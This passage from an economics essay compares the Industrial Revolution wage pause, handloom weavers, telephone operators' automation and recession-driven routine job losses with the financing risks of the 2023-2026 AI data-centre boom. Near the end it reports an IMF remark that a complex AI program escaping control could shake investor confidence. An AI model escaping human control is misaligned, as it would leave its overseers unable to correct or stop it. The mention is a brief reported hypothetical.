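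| Technical progress (Allen) | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Capital growth needed | 1.3% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Actual capital growth | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.9% |

Capital fell behind during the three decades when wages stagnated, then caught up over the next three, when wages began to rise. Allen's figures imply slower capital growth after 1830 than Crafts's do, so the shortage may have eased but not ended by 1860.

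Population growth made the shortage worse. When Allen removes it from the model, wages rise almost in line with output. When he removes the faster technical progress instead, output per worker and inequality stay where they were. He concludes that income had to shift to property owners, because otherwise nobody would have saved enough to pay for the machines. This assumes that Britain had to finance its own investment, when foreign lenders could have shortened the period in which wages lagged.

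The model reproduces the timing of the pause, although Allen fitted it only to total output and to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. But he reports that it works almost as well when refitted to Gregory Clark's wage figures, which show a smaller pause. Its success is therefore evidence that capital scarcity could have held back wages, but doesn't show how far they lagged.

### What a week's pay bought

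Crafts compares four estimates of real wage growth between 1780 and 1840. Charles Feinstein's is 12 percent, which rises to 18 percent with Allen's price index. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35 percent, and Clark estimates 46.5 percent. Crafts also recalculates Allen's estimate of growth in output per worker, lowering it from 46 percent to 39 percent. On Clark's estimate, real wages grew more than output per worker, so there was no pause over the period as a whole.

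Clark and Feinstein largely agree about how much money workers earned but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, explain that Clark calculated the price of bread from the price of wheat because he suspected that bakers were selling worse bread. Allen used the recorded price of a standard loaf whose quality the law defined. Clark also originally gave bread and flour 18.5 percent of a family's budget, partly based on a 1734 political pamphlet, but later raised the figure. Feinstein gave them about 30 percent.

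Allen kept Clark's figures for rents, which are based on what charities' tenants paid, and combined them with most of Feinstein's food prices. His index seems the best of the three because it relies most on prices that people paid. With this index, wages still lag behind output per worker, but by less than in Allen's headline numbers. Wages grew by 18 percent and output per worker by 39 percent.

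War and food prices make the record harder to interpret. Britain was at war with France for most of 1793 to 1815, and grain was expensive. The Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, then kept food prices high until 1846. Employers changed money wages slowly while prices jumped, so workers look better off in 1821 than in 1819 mainly because food had become cheaper. Some historians think these events explain most of the pause. Allen replies that his model produces the pause without them, but this is a weak argument against them, because expensive food could have caused part of the harm that the model attributes to scarce capital.

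Crafts thinks even slow wage growth was an achievement. Population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820, more than twice the rate the economy could previously support without wages falling. If the earlier pattern had held, real wages would have dropped by about a quarter.

### Did labour's share fall?

A worker's pay can lag behind output without the labour share falling. Suppose a mill sells 100 yards of cloth for £100 and pays £60 in wages. New machines double its output and competition halves the price, so the mill still takes in £100 and pays £60 in wages. The workers' share of revenue is still 60 percent. If the price of bread hasn't changed, they can buy no more of it, although each produces twice as much cloth, and the gain has gone to people who buy cloth.

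Many of those buyers lived abroad. Cotton goods made up 42 percent of British exports in 1814–16, and Britain's export prices fell by almost half relative to its import prices between 1801 and 1840. Crafts therefore argues that measuring labour's share requires adjusting wages for the prices of what Britain produced, not of what workers bought. On this basis, labour's share rose slightly. Profits still grew as a share of income, but at the expense of landowners.

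The table gives the speed of the change in percentage points of national income per decade. Clark's figures are as Crafts reports them, and land rents make up the rest of national income.

| Estimate | Labour share, 1800 | Labour share, 1840 | Change per decade | Profit share, 1800 | Profit share, 1840 | Change per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen (2009) | 55.8% | 49.0% | −1.7 | 25.9% | 38.5% | +3.2 |
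| Allen (2019), for 1798 and 1846 | 56.6% | 56.6% | 0.0 | 25.4% | 33.2% | +1.6 |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | +0.9 | 25.9% | 28.3% | +0.6 |
| Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% | +1.7 | 24.6% | 24.7% | 0.0 |

Allen had partly anticipated the objection in 2009 by also calculating labour's share from money wages and money income, which avoids choosing a price index. He found a fall from 50 percent in 1801 to 45 percent in 1841, but he used older estimates of national income than Crafts did. His later work, based on lists of social classes and their incomes compiled at the time, shows no change in labour's share. Labour's share probably fell little, if at all, while estimates of the rise in the profit share range from nothing to about three points a decade.

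Even by Allen's 2009 estimate, labour's share fell more slowly than the typical American decline of 2.2 points a decade between 1996 and 2022. His figures show one much faster decade, from 1810 to 1820, when the share dropped from 54.1 to 48.3 percent. That is still only a little over half a point a year, and the decade included the end of the Napoleonic Wars and a sharp fall in prices.

### The handloom weavers

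National averages can hide a disaster in one trade. In the 1770s and 1780s, cotton-spinning machines made yarn cheap and put women who spun at home out of work. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, a University of Oxford working paper, dates the effects on these households from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s. But cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, who worked on handlooms in their cottages while merchants supplied the yarn and paid by the piece. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so many people took it up.

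The table uses figures from Allen (2017), *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*. A power loom was a weaving machine driven by an engine, usually in a factory.

| Year | Cotton handloom weavers | Power looms | Share of cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none | 0% |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
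| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Handloom weavers earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806, twice as much as workers in cotton factories. By 1820 they earned 99 pence and by 1830 they earned 75, while factory pay stayed close to 120. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce the accounts of a family of six near Colne in Lancashire. In 1814 the family could earn 52 shillings a week, which left almost 47 after loom repairs, rent and similar costs. In 1833 it could earn 12 shillings, which left less than 8 for food and clothing.

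If weavers worked all year, their total pay fell from about £9.6 million in 1806 to £5.1 million in 1820. That loss is less than 2 percent of national income, which was about £232 million in 1801. Workers in one trade can therefore lose more than half their earnings without much effect on labour's share of national income.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in weavers' pay mainly to the power loom, but the timing suggests that other causes contributed. Power looms wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820, when weavers' pay had already fallen by almost 60 percent. The number of weavers had grown by 30 percent since 1806, and the end of the war had disrupted trade. Overcrowding in the trade probably caused much of the early fall in pay, and the power loom then prevented a recovery.

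The weavers' high pay had also made the power loom worth developing. Edmund Cartwright had the idea in 1784 and spent about £30,000 without producing a loom that made money. William Horrocks patented a better power loom in 1802. Its shuttle crossed the cloth 35 times a minute on average, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. It could still compete because factories ran for longer hours and employed women, who earned less, and because another new machine prepared the yarn so that one weaver and an assistant could run two looms.

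Allen calculates that a standard piece of cloth sold for about 300 pence at the weavers' peak wages, and that Horrocks's loom could match this price at 33 crossings of the shuttle a minute. If weavers had earned only 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the price would have been 245 pence, and a power loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute to compete. Looms did not reach that speed until about 1820. Irish linen weaving supports the argument that higher wages encouraged mechanisation. Manufacturers there kept using handlooms in the 1840s, when labour was cheap, and switched to power looms after the Famine raised wages.

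### Why people stayed

The number of handloom weavers hardly changed between 1820 and 1832, although their earnings had become miserable. The historian David Landes thought they stayed because they valued their independence. A weaver at home could choose when to start, work beside the children and talk or sing at the loom, while a factory worker had to obey a supervisor for twelve hours or more.

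Few handloom weavers had a better job to go to. Factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. The other main job in the cotton industry, spinning, was already mechanised. Few other industries in Lancashire were growing fast enough to absorb the men, and going back to farming was hard because landowners had enclosed much of the common land. Poor relief and private charity also made it easier to stay by keeping many families alive where they were.

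Factories employed 15,000 weavers in 1823 and 49,000 in 1825. Then the cotton trade collapsed. The Colne family's possible earnings fell from 19 shillings a week in 1825 to less than 12 in 1826. This was a sudden shock by the two-year standard, although the trade had been declining for twenty years. That April, weavers in east Lancashire rose in protest. Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* concludes that by the end of the slump their way of life had been torn apart.

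### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that "machinery did not lessen the demand for labour". Two years later he added a chapter to his main book explaining that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' protests probably influenced him, though they have found no direct proof.

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that mechanised spinning helped workers because it created more work in weaving, while mechanised weaving hurt them because it created no comparable new work. Even in cotton factories, workers' real wages fell by about 10 percent between 1806 and 1820 and rose little before about 1850, while productivity rose sharply. Workers could not bargain collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that pay improved later because railways and heavy industry created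 new tasks, and because unions and wider voting rights gave workers more power.

Allen puts more weight on the stock of capital, which had caught up by the middle of the century. We can't tell the two explanations apart by timing, because capital, new tasks and workers' political power all grew in the same decades. Capital and new tasks may also have raised wages together, since a railway needs investment as well as drivers, clerks and signalmen.

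Some new work had appeared even earlier. Crafts, using Allen's later estimates, reports that the lower middle class grew from 8.6 percent of families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. Few of the new jobs would have suited a fifty-year-old lifelong handloom weaver.

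## Telephone operators and routine jobs, when automation came quickly

British handloom weavers competed with the power loom for about forty years, but machines took over the work of American telephone operators within minutes, on a different date in each city. In 1920 most callers still spoke to an operator, who connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones, was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up about half of its staff. Nearly all of them were young, white, American-born women.

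Connecting calls by hand became more expensive as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call everyone who already had a telephone. Ten subscribers can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. With a dial telephone, callers made their own connections. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange. Inventors had built such systems by the early 1890s, but AT&T only began recommending them to its regional companies in 1917, for large cities. Its engineers expected dial systems to cut the number of operators in those cities by up to 80 percent. The remaining operators would handle long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

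### Lawrence in 1924, Lowell in 1939

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, measured how the change affected workers by comparing cities that switched at different times. They used AT&T's records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date each city's switch, then matched the dates to the censuses of 1910 to 1940. Most of their results come from 2,845 cities with 100,000 people or fewer in 1920, because smaller cities usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had switched by the 1940 census.

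Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. The dial telephone might have caused a fall in young women's employment in the 1920s if the fall happened only in Lawrence, but probably not if it happened in both towns. Feigenbaum and Gross made this comparison across all the cities, allowing for differences in size.

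The results do not appear to come from AT&T picking cities where jobs were already plentiful. A city's population explained the timing of the switch far better than any other factor measured, and employment had followed similar paths in both groups of cities beforehand. Controlling for expected job growth did not change the results.

After a switch to automation, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. Operator jobs had been about 2 percent of the group's jobs, but the loss affected a larger share of women because up to 40 percent of operators left each year and had to be replaced. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

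### The operators ten years later

Historians find it hard to follow women from one census to the next because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this by using family trees that relatives had built on the website FamilySearch. They traced more than 27,000 operators to the next census and compared them with working women of similar age and family background in the same neighbourhoods.

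Operators whose city switched to automatic dialing were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a drop of about a third. Few moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to switchboards in hotels and offices. The effect was largest for women over 25, who were the most likely to have made a career of the job and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all.

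Those who still had jobs tended to work in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than the occupations of operators in cities that had not switched. This figure is based on women's typical pay in each occupation in 1940, so it leaves out pay cuts for anyone who stayed in the same occupation.

A census every ten years also can't show how long the women were out of work. A survey by the government's Women's Bureau, which Feigenbaum and Gross cite, gives some idea. It followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later the telephone company had taken back 18 of them, and 33 had found work elsewhere, mostly in shops, offices, factories and private switchboards. The other 27 had done neither. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed for a time and earned less than before.

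### Why the next generation found other work

By contrast, women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as young women before it. The estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, slightly more than the share of all young women who had lost operator jobs, so a loss of that size is unlikely but possible.

The table shows how the jobs of working women aged 16 to 25 changed after a switch.

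| Occupation | Change in share of working women (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 |

The changes for sales clerks and other office clerks are too small to distinguish from chance. Women in their early twenties mostly moved into secretarial work, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often took waitressing jobs, which paid less.

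Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations. Employers might have hired these women because their wages had fallen, but the 1940 census shows no clear fall. That evidence is weak, since it could miss a change of up to 10 percent. The young women did not push other workers out of these occupations. Dial telephones also did not make other businesses much more productive, since telephone charges usually went up after a switch to dial, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

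The explanation they find most convincing is that employers found new uses for these workers. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had never had help with patient notes, for example, might now hire a stenographer.

The women were also lucky that office work was expanding nationally, from about 20 percent of working women's jobs outside farming in 1900 to nearly 50 percent in 1950. Handloom weavers in the 1820s had no such growing occupation to move into. AT&T refused to hire Black operators until after 1940, so the women who lost these opportunities had more alternatives than many others.

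Even with these advantages, young women's employment fell after a switch in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe. The adjustment was also weaker in cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men.

### Why the country hardly noticed

About 3 million white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 had jobs in 1930. If every city had switched to dial telephones on the same night, and each had lost 1.5 percent of these jobs, about 45,000 would have disappeared at once. But the share of AT&T's telephones with dials rose from 32 percent in 1930 to 60 percent in 1940, or less than 3 percent of the network a year. At that pace, about 1,250 jobs would have disappeared each year. This estimate is crude because it applies results from smaller cities to the whole country, although Feigenbaum and Gross found similar effects in large cities.

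The network's growth also hid the job losses. The telephone industry employed 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, even as hundreds of exchanges switched to dial. The number had fallen to 153,000 by 1940.

AT&T could not easily have moved much faster, because its two dozen regional companies made their own decisions and each exchange needed two or three years of preparation. In separate research, Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial equipment at first paid for itself only in larger markets, so it spread as the equipment improved and cities grew. On 4 June 1978, dial service replaced AT&T's last operators who connected local calls by hand, on Santa Catalina Island in California.

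The Depression slowed the change further, because AT&T invested less. By contrast, routine jobs in America seem to have disappeared fastest during recent recessions.

### Routine jobs in American recessions

Routine jobs are those in which people follow set procedures, such as bookkeeping, filing or working on an assembly line. Many of them need moderate skill and pay middling wages. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2020) finds that essentially all the loss of routine jobs in the United States over the previous few decades happened during economic downturns. It also attributes the jobless recoveries that followed recent recessions to this loss. In a jobless recovery, such as the one after the 2001 recession, total employment is slow to recover even once output is growing again.

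AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) claims that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. That claim is too strong, because not all routine job losses are due to automation. Routine jobs also disappear when companies move work abroad or customers buy less.

Job losses can also be concentrated in recessions when automation is steady. Suppose there are 100 routine jobs. Machines eliminate 1 each year, and growing orders add 1 in each of nine good years, so the total stays at 100. In the tenth year a recession reduces orders, which eliminates another 4 jobs, and the total falls to 95. The entire net loss comes in the recession, although machines eliminated the same number of jobs every year. To show that recessions speed up automation, economists need evidence of what employers did differently during them.

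### What employers asked for after 2008

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, used a database of nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to compare metropolitan areas where the recession of 2007 to 2009 was severe with areas where it was milder. Employers in the harder-hit areas raised their skill requirements more, particularly for routine office jobs.

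These employers seem to have raised their requirements because they had reorganised the work around new technology and wanted people who could use it. Requirements rose more in the areas and companies that invested more in equipment, and wages in routine office occupations rose relative to others. The large number of applicants may have made employers choosier, but the higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, when national unemployment was back to about 5 percent.

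Job advertisements show whom companies wanted to hire, so they are only indirect evidence about whom those companies had dismissed. Hershbein and Kahn reported in an earlier version of their study that some of the change also came from newer firms replacing older ones. A recession can therefore speed up automation even if no manager decides to automate a clerk's job, because firms that use old methods close and firms that use new ones grow.

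### Why companies wait

If companies put off replacing staff until business is slow and disruption costs less, an AI bust could speed up automation. The delay can also turn steady technical progress into sudden job losses.

Imagine a company with 100 clerks. Every year, software improves enough to replace two more of them, and each clerk replaced saves 1 unit a year. The company will replace the clerks if three years of savings cover the cost of reorganising. Reorganising costs 60 units when the company is busy, mostly in lost sales, and 15 in a slump.

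| Year | Clerks the software could replace | Savings over three years | Net gain if busy | Net gain in a slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | −48 | −3 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | −36 | +9 |
| 6 | 12 | 36 | −24 | +21 |
| 8 | 16 | 48 | −12 | +33 |

If business stays good, the company waits until year 10 to dismiss clerks. If a slump comes in year 6, it dismisses 12 at once, even though the software has improved at the same pace throughout. If fifty companies in a city do the same, 600 clerks start looking for work in one year. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* reproduces a comment in which Hershbein and Kahn warn that workers may find it especially hard to adjust because the changes are "episodic, concentrated in recessions".

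The example assumes that the company can afford the software in a slump. AT&T had to buy switching equipment and new telephones for a whole city, and it cut back when money was short. Companies also generally spend less on computers and software in recessions (Graetz and Michaels, 2017, *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*).

### The same technology in other countries

Computers and industrial robots spread through all the rich economies, so if they caused jobless recoveries in the United States, they should have caused them elsewhere too. Graetz and Michaels tested this with 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. In the United States, employment grew by a little over 5 percent in the two years after a typical recession before 1990, but by just under 1 percent after later ones. Across the 17 countries, output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before,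 but the recovery in hours worked did not slow significantly.

They also compared industries that rely heavily on routine work, such as banking and retail, with those that rely on it less, such as education. The table shows how much the growth of hours worked changed after 1985 in an industry whose reliance on routine work was one standard deviation above average, relative to an average industry.

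| Change in annual growth of hours (percentage points) | All 17 countries | United States only |
|---|---|---|
| Recession year | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| First year after | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Second year after | +0.2 | −0.7 |

Only the American figure for the first year after a recession is clearly different from zero. It supports Jaimovich and Siu's account of the United States, but the other countries show no similar pattern. Industries where robots could do more of the work didn't recover more slowly after 1985 either. Industries that used more computers and software had somewhat slower job growth in the first year of recovery, but not in the second.

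Comparing industries could miss some of the effect of automation. A bank that replaces 20 clerks with 20 analysts, for example, has automated routine work without changing its total hours. Graetz and Michaels also grouped workers by education. Those with a middling level of education did not recover more slowly from recessions after 1985, but there were some signs that recessions had become worse for them. Job losses could therefore still be concentrated in recessions, even in countries where hiring later recovers normally.

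Graetz and Michaels suggest that American policies and institutions may explain the difference. Longer unemployment benefits might have slowed the return to work, and weaker unions might have made it easier to replace staff in a slump. American companies may also have used the new technology differently.

The second explanation fits the example of the clerks, since a company can dismiss 12 people at once only if nothing stops it. In Germany, a government scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, replaces part of the pay that workers lose when their employer cuts their hours. AI Frontiers credits it with helping Germany avoid a rise in unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis. A German company with software that could replace 12 clerks would have had less reason to dismiss them that year.

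## The AI data-centre boom of 2023 to 2026

The current boom took off after OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Developing such systems and running them for millions of users takes huge amounts of computing power, so the companies that already owned the largest data centres, known as hyperscalers, began ordering more. They had made their money from online shopping, advertising and software, and from renting computers to other businesses.

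*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) compiles capital spending figures for five of them from company accounts and forecasts. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Company | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
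| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Percent of US GDP | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Van Nieuwerburgh gives a higher 2026 figure for the same five companies, more than $800 billion. The 2027 column is much less certain. No company had published a forecast for that year, so Wachter and Wachter estimated it from contracts, leases and orders.

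The last row is a rough guide because the companies' totals cover the whole world and include things like Amazon's warehouses, but the table also leaves out smaller builders, five of which spent about $38 billion in 2025. Furman's figure for data centres inside the United States, 2.5 percent of GDP, is close to the 2026 forecast. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) puts American spending on data centres, their equipment and computer factories at only 0.8 percent of GDP. The two figures probably differ because they count different amounts of the equipment.

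### Ten trillion dollars by 2032

Van Nieuwerburgh estimated the cost of the whole build-out from the cost of one data centre. A 200-megawatt campus for developing AI uses as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes. The buildings cost about $2.2 billion, the power connections $0.4 billion and the computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Announced and planned projects could add up to 200 gigawatts of capacity between 2026 and 2032, equal to a thousand such campuses, at a cost of $8.2 trillion.

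That estimate dates from March 2026. By October it had risen to more than $10 trillion over seven years, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Wall Street Journal*. The table compares the estimate with Van Nieuwerburgh's averages for earlier American booms.

| Boom | Average spending a year, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| Railroads, 1865–1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1 |
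| Interstate highways, 1956–1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 0.8 |
| AI data centres, to 2032 (projected) | 3.6 |

The comparison is between planned spending and things that people actually built. In March the United States had about 50 gigawatts of data centres and another 36 under construction. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, those 36 would cost about $1.5 trillion, a small part of the $10 trillion. Connecting a large site to the electricity grid can take several years, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes a large part of the advanced chips. Much of the $10 trillion may therefore never be spent.

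The BIS thinks shortages of electricity and chips could make over-investment worse. Companies that fear running out sign long contracts to secure supplies, and must honour those contracts even if customers don't appear.

### Who lends the money

The hyperscalers paid for the first part of the boom out of profits. As spending outgrew their cash flow, they and their suppliers turned to borrowing. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, bond sales by AI firms rose from $79 billion in 2023 to $243 billion in 2025, or from under 4 percent to about 8 percent of all bonds sold by non-financial companies.

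AI-related firms have also borrowed through private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. These loans rose from almost nothing in 2016 to $200 billion by 2025. The investment bank Morgan Stanley, whose estimates Van Nieuwerburgh reports, expects private credit to supply about $800 billion of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers will need for extra computing from 2025 to 2028.

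Private credit funds that sell to ordinary savers have already faced mounting requests for repayment, and the BIS reports that some sold assets to return the money although their contracts did not require it. Banks and insurers have money in private credit as well. If a fund had to stop lending, this would also hurt borrowers outside AI, mostly small and medium-sized firms that employ a lot of people.

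AI labs, the companies that develop the models, are in a weaker financial position than the hyperscalers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and couldn't finance such large projects by themselves. They rent computing power from hyperscalers, whose good credit ratings make lenders willing to fund the buildings.

### A lease that Meta can leave

Van Nieuwerburgh uses the Hyperion data-centre project to show how the newer deals work. Hyperion will cost around $30 billion. Meta sold 80 percent of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion, so debt covers about 90 percent of the project's value.

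Meta's lease on the site runs from 2029 to 2049 in five four-year periods, and Meta can leave at the end of each. If it leaves, the owners sell the property, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum price. If the minimum were $20 billion and the site sold for $12 billion, for example, Meta would owe $8 billion.

The joint venture pays 6.58 percent interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The extra interest adds more than $5 billion over the life of the debt. Meta accepts this because neither the future rent nor the guarantee counts as debt in its published accounts, although it will have to pay one or the other. The credit rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers have promised about $970 billion in rent, of which $660 billion does not appear on their balance sheets.

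Hyperion's lenders are fairly safe as long as Meta can pay. Other landlords face more risk, since a hyperscaler with too much capacity would probably give up rented data centres before its own. Lenders typically finance 70 to 80 percent of such buildings and their power supply. If a building worth 100 carries 75 of debt and its value drops to 60, the owner loses its entire stake of 25 and the lenders lose 15.

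Investors used to buy data-centre property as a relatively safe asset. Shares in the listed companies that own it once moved about half as much as the stock market, but in recent years they have moved about as much as the market. These shares would probably fall along with others in a crash.

### Investments that return as orders

In circular financing, a supplier invests in or lends to a customer, who then buys the supplier's products. In the AI boom, chip makers and hyperscalers buy shares in AI labs or in smaller companies that rent out computing, and those companies commit to years of purchases.

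Suppose a chip maker pays 100 for shares in a lab, and the lab spends the 100 on chips that cost 30 to make. The chip maker reports revenue of 100 and a profit of 70, although its cash has fallen by 30. The shares may be worth far more than 100 if the lab prospers, but if it fails, the chip maker loses the 30 it spent making the chips, as well as a large customer.

This resembles the vendor financing that hurt Lucent. Lucent's customers had to repay loans on fixed dates, but a lab that sold shares owes its investors nothing until it makes money, so it is less likely to collapse suddenly. Outsiders still have trouble judging how much of the demand would exist without the supplier's money, and the BIS notes that companies disclose little about the terms of these deals.

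The labs' commitments also support other companies' investment plans. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of computing on Amazon's own chips. If the labs could not raise enough money to meet those commitments, Amazon would have less reason to build data centres.

### Chips instead of track

A railway company that built too early still owned a railway twenty years later. AI companies have less time to wait for demand to catch up, because computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a new data-centre campus. Chips become obsolete within years, while fibre-optic cable stays in the ground and engineers replace only the equipment at its ends, according to *The AI bubble's shaky math* in Arab News.

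If the equipment on Van Nieuwerburgh's $8.2 billion campus lasts five years and the rest lasts thirty, the campus loses about $1.2 billion of value a year. If everything lasted thirty years, it would lose less than $0.3 billion. Because the equipment wears out sooner, the campus has to earn about four times as much each year to cover wear and ageing.

Investors who bought chips in 2026 will know within a few years whether they have lost their money, because chips lose their value quickly. British railway companies took until the early 1860s to earn what investors had expected in the 1840s, and a chip would be scrap after that long. Chips are also riskier security for lenders than aircraft or buildings, which keep their value much longer.

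The short life of AI chips could also shorten a slump. The spare fibre of 2001 sat unused for more than a decade, but spare chips would age quickly, and customers who still wanted AI would soon need new ones. The buildings and power connections would remain, though they may also become outdated. Server racks once drew 5 to 10 kilowatts but now draw 80 to 120, and many older data centres can't power or cool them.

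### Why rivals build too much

Companies that understand these risks can still have good reasons to keep building. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models the boom as a contest in which companies spend to win one of a few dominant positions. An extra data centre brings its owner some new customers and some taken from rivals, but only the new customers add to the industry's income.

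A small example shows how this leads to too much building. Three companies build data centres that cost 10 each. If they build six in total, each centre earns 22, and each additional centre lowers every centre's earnings by 2.

| Centres per company | Total centres | Earnings per centre | Industry profit | Industry profit if earnings halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 22 | 72 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 | 54 | −18 |
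| 4 | 12 | 10 | 0 | −60 |

With two centres each, the three companies make 24 apiece. If one of them builds a third, earnings per centre drop to 10, and that company makes 30 while the others make 20. The others therefore build a third as well, and all three end up with 18. None builds a fourth, because a company that did would make only 16. The industry ends up with nine centres, 1.5 times the six that would have been most profitable. With five companies, the same arithmetic gives ten centres.

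The working paper's own figure is also around 1.5 times the efficient level, but it comes from a more elaborate model. The paper bases the model's values on company accounts and the terms of disclosed deals, and describes this baseline as conservative. The figure rises to about three times if demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more AI when the price falls. An extra data centre then finds few new customers and earns most of its money by taking business from rivals. The model also assumes that the winners take most of the market, so a firm that finishes slightly ahead gains much more than a slightly larger share.

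Debt and early investment add to the danger. Companies that invest early get a head start, but they commit money before anyone knows how much AI will earn. If revenue disappoints, companies in debt have to sell specialised chips, and the likely buyers are other AI companies that are also short of money. Chip prices then fall sharply, and losses are larger for companies that borrowed more. Because the companies own stakes in one another, one failure can weaken several others.

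The BIS's annual report includes a related calculation in which AI turns out half as productive as expected and investors withdraw some of their funding. If the companies have committed enough by then, the industry as a whole loses money, as in the last column of the table.

Past booms support the basic mechanism. British railway companies built extra lines to keep rivals out of their territory, and the number of long-distance carriers in Chicago grew from about five to twenty. The model's assumption about the reward for being first is weaker. If customers can switch easily between several AI systems of similar quality, being first is worth less and companies have less reason to race.

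The annual report also measures the industry's gain as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments. That omits whatever customers gain beyond the price they pay, which was large for both railways and the internet. Nobody yet knows how elastic the demand for AI is, so the range from 1.5 to 3 indicates the direction of the error more reliably than its size. Wachter and Wachter make the opposite assumption, that companies expect at least to break even, and infer future growth from the spending.

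### The IMF's three scenarios

In its October 2026 forecasts, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) credits AI investment with offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). Its main forecast is global growth of 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). That forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate.

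The IMF worked out three other paths for AI. In the best, businesses adopt AI widely, productivity rises and inflation stays under control. In another, AI is as useful as expected but chip makers and other suppliers can't meet demand, so inflation and interest rates rise before the benefits arrive. In the worst, AI or the profits from it fall far short of expectations, so American investment and Asian exports drop, share prices crash and the dollar weakens.

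That bust would cut global growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. If growth would otherwise have matched the 3.4 percent forecast for 2027, it could fall to about 2.1 percent. The IMF said that the scenario is not a forecast and did not say which of the three is most likely. It added that investors could also lose confidence if a complex AI program escaped control or someone used one for a devastating cyberattack.

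The IMF was already warning in October 2025 that an AI bubble might burst, as Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) reported. Its earlier estimate of the damage was smaller, though. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published that January, estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices with tighter credit would lower global growth by about 0.4 points. The new figure is three times as large, but much of the difference comes from assuming a bust instead of a moderate fall. The boom had also grown in the meantime, so a bust would do more damage. The larger figure doesn't mean that the IMF considers a bust three times as likely.

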